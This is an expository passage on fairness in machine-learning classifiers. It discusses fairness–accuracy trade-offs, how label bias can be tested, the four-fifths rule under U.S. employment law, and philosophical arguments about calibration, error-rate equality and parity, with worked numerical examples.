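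### When the features are less informative for one group

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, also object to judging accuracy against biased data, but they assume the labels are correct. In their theory, the trade-off arises because the features separate positive and negative cases less clearly in the unprivileged group, perhaps because of past differences in opportunity. Their fairness criterion is equal opportunity. They also assume that half of each group has a positive outcome, so the lower bound under parity is 0.

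In their example, exam scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group. The most accurate cutoff is 2 for the privileged group, which rejects 2.3% of its qualified people, and 2.5 for the unprivileged group, which rejects 6.7%. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates but raises the unprivileged group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%, because more unqualified people pass.

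Dutta and colleagues prove that an "ideal" distribution always exists for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the example, unqualified people in the unprivileged group would average 0 instead of 1. A cutoff of 2 would then be best for both groups, with an error rate of 2.3% in each.

This is weak evidence about any actual dataset. The theorem guarantees that an ideal distribution exists whether or not the exam is biased, and Dutta and colleagues note that there can be more than one. They suggest choosing one close to the observed data, but a distribution close to the data isn't necessarily the true one.

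They advise collecting more features. They prove that a new feature makes the outcomes easier to separate if and only if it provides information about the outcome that the existing features don't. In the example, suppose qualified people in the unprivileged group average 2 on a second test and unqualified people average 1. Adding that test would cut the group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%. Better features would help with the trade-off they describe, but can't reduce a minimum error that comes from a gap in true base rates.

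### How could someone show that labels are biased?

An employer can't conclude that its labels are biased just because the base rates differ. *Unlocking Fairness* and *Recovering from Biased Data* both assume what the true labels look like, and Wick and colleagues say their conclusions don't apply where the assumptions fail. More data of the same kind may not settle the question either. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) gives two causal models that produce the same data but call for different judgments about fairness.

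The triangle inequality at least shows how much label error a claim of bias requires. If a fraction $\ell_a$ of group $a$ has the wrong label, the group's recorded base rate is at most $\ell_a$ away from the true one. Writing $p_a^*$ for the true base rate,

$$|p_0-p_1|\;\le\;|p_0^*-p_1^*|+\ell_0+\ell_1 .$$

Anyone who attributes the whole gap of 0.3 to the records has to show that the fractions of wrong labels in the two groups sum to at least 0.3. In the Broward County data, the recorded gap is 0.12, so the fractions would have to sum to at least 0.12.

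A specific theory of bias can also be checked against the data. In *How to be Fair?*, Favier and Calders describe conditions that the observed data must satisfy if a given kind of bias has corrupted a fair population. For example, suppose the theory is that an assessor gave a random half of group 1's qualified people the wrong label. Then no type of applicant in group 1 could have a positive label more than half of the time, apart from sampling error. The earlier two-value score gives 20 people in group 1 a calibrated score of 0.7, so this theory can't be right for those data.

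The most direct way to check the records is to assess some people again. If the records are accurate, none of the 70 people recorded as unqualified in group 1 is qualified, but if the assessor missed half of the group's qualified people, 30 of the 70 are. In that case, a reliable second assessment of ten of the 70, chosen at random, would have only a 0.2% chance of finding no qualified person.

Reoffending is much harder to check than job skills, because many crimes never lead to an arrest. Blum and Stangl cite evidence that some alleged crimes are similarly common across groups but lead to arrest at very different rates. This supports the claim that the labels are biased for those crimes, but it doesn't show how large the error is in a dataset that mixes many kinds of offense.

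### Why trade-offs are often small in practice

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) reported negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in public policy problems from education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each problem, a program could help only a limited number of people. The researchers adjusted the selections so that people who needed help were equally likely to receive it in each group, and this hardly reduced the share of selected people who needed help.

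Their result, which uses equal true positive rates as the fairness criterion, doesn't conflict with Zhao and Gordon's theorem. The groups' selection rates can still be far apart, so the theorem's lower bound may be small or zero.

Bell and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, revisited the conflict between equal predictive values and equal error rates. They found that many models can satisfy all the criteria at once if a small difference between groups is allowed on each measure, even when base rates differ moderately.

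The running example shows how much a tolerance can help. With a tolerance of 0.10 on the predictive value and on both error rates, a fairly ordinary classifier passes:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| False negative rate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Selection rate | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

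Whether this counts as fair depends on whether a difference of 0.10 matters. Qualified people in group 0 are 1.5 times as likely to be rejected as those in group 1, and the gap in selection rates is larger than the gap on any of the three criteria. The approximate version of the theorem shows that allowing selection rates to differ by a given amount would lower Zhao and Gordon's bound by that amount.

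### The four-fifths guideline

American employment practice has long tolerated some difference in selection rates between groups. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Selection rates of 0.60 and 0.48 satisfy this rule, the 80 percent rule mentioned earlier, and lower the minimum joint error in the running example from 0.3 to 0.18.

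More generally, when group 0 has the higher base rate and the data determine the outcome, the lowest joint error possible under the guideline is $0.8p_0-p_1$, or 0 if that is negative. This is $0.2p_0$ lower than the minimum under exact parity, unless it reaches 0 first. The reduction is small when positive outcomes are rare. In the Adult data, where the base rates are 0.310 and 0.113, the minimum falls only from 0.197 to 0.135.

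An employer who hired exactly the qualified people in the running example would fail the test, since 0.30 is half of 0.60. That wouldn't by itself make the hiring unlawful. The ratio is a rule of thumb for choosing which practices to examine, and the guidelines recognize that a smaller difference can still matter and a larger one may be due to chance. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The other side can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative with less impact.

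U.S. law also restricts how an employer may close the gap. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The most accurate classifiers under parity generally use a different threshold for each group, so an employer may not be able to use them even if it accepts the loss of accuracy.

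In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. But an executive order can't repeal the provisions of Title VII, and workers can also bring their own lawsuits under that law.

### Is parity the right demand when base rates differ?

Accurate labels don't settle whether an employer should accept a gap in selection rates. Suppose only 30 people in group 1 are qualified because local schools excluded the others from the necessary courses. The records are correct, but the gap results from an injustice, and hiring in proportion to current qualifications passes that injustice on. Someone who thinks jobs should go to people with the potential to do them could say that the employer should predict potential instead of current qualifications. If potential is equally common in both groups, parity is compatible with predicting it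 perfectly.

This argument is strongest where people can learn on the job. If the job is surgery, selecting 30 people who can't yet do the job would harm patients, whatever the reason they lack training. An employer or a government could instead pay for the missing courses. If that raised group 1's base rate from 0.3 to 0.5, the lowest joint error under parity would fall from 0.3 to 0.1.

The main philosophical objection to equalizing rates is that a decision threshold should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is, as Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning*. If wrongly selecting someone is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, the right cutoff is a probability of 0.75, regardless of base rates. Different thresholds for different groups can be fair if mistakes harm one group more than another, but otherwise they treat people with the same probability differently.

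Long's objection is to equalizing false positive rates, but it also applies to parity. For the two-value score, the most accurate classifier under parity has thresholds of 0.7 for group 0 and 0.3 for group 1. It would reject someone from group 0 who has a 65% chance of being qualified and select someone from group 1 who has a 35% chance.

Long illustrates the argument with a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are mistakes, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. Long argues that a student in section 2 has no reason to prefer section 1, since the teacher would have graded the same paper the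 same way there. He concludes that the student therefore has no complaint of unfairness between the groups.

The example leaves out why the rates differ. If the teacher applies the same rubric to both sections, the error rates for A papers can differ only if the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers. The student may have no complaint about the teacher but could still object that the rubric is less reliable for identifying good work from section 2. In hiring, the objection would be that the features are less informative about one group's qualified people, which is the problem Dutta and colleagues describe.

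In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) tries to remove such complications by using coins. The two-value score can illustrate this. Suppose there are 100 people in each of two rooms, and each person has a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, either 0.7 or 0.2. Room 0 has 80 coins labeled 0.7, and room 1 has 20. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. No one could predict better, and the predictor ignores the rooms. Yet among the coins that land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for about 60% in room 0 and 9% in room 1. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates don't by themselves make a predictor unfair, and that of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups is a plausible requirement for fairness.

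The example assumes the printed chances are correct. With biased labels, a score can be calibrated to the records and still be wrong about people. If the assessor missed half of the qualified people in group 1, such a score averages 0.3 for that group instead of 0.6. Long accepts this point about COMPAS, since rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending, and says the scores therefore need correcting. His argument for calibration thus supports correcting for proven label bias, which could bring selection rates closer together.

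Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the right fairness criterion depends on how decisions affect people. They treat unfairness as a form of wrongful discrimination, which in their cases requires one group to end up worse off. In their first case, men and women use a film recommender's scores to decide what to watch. Watching a good film is worth 1 to the viewer, watching a bad one is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, men generally choose worse films, so the lack of calibration is unfair.

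Equal error rates wouldn't fix this. Suppose men and women watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the men had a 10% chance of enjoying each one and the women had a 40% chance. The men then lose an average of 0.8 per film, and the women lose 0.2.

In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge uses a high-risk or low-risk label to decide on parole, and the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If this happens equally often to men and women who would not reoffend, neither group is worse off, even if the label is not calibrated. They point out that this depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend. Averaged over all prisoners, the harm can be unequal even when the error rates are equal, because one group has a larger share of people whom the judge could wrongly keep in prison.

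The same method gives a case for parity. If being rejected harms every applicant equally, qualified or not, the average harm in a group is proportional to its rejection rate, and the groups are equally well off only if their selection rates are equal. This could reasonably describe a lottery for places in a public program that would benefit everyone. It fits loans less well, because a borrower who can't repay may be better off without one.
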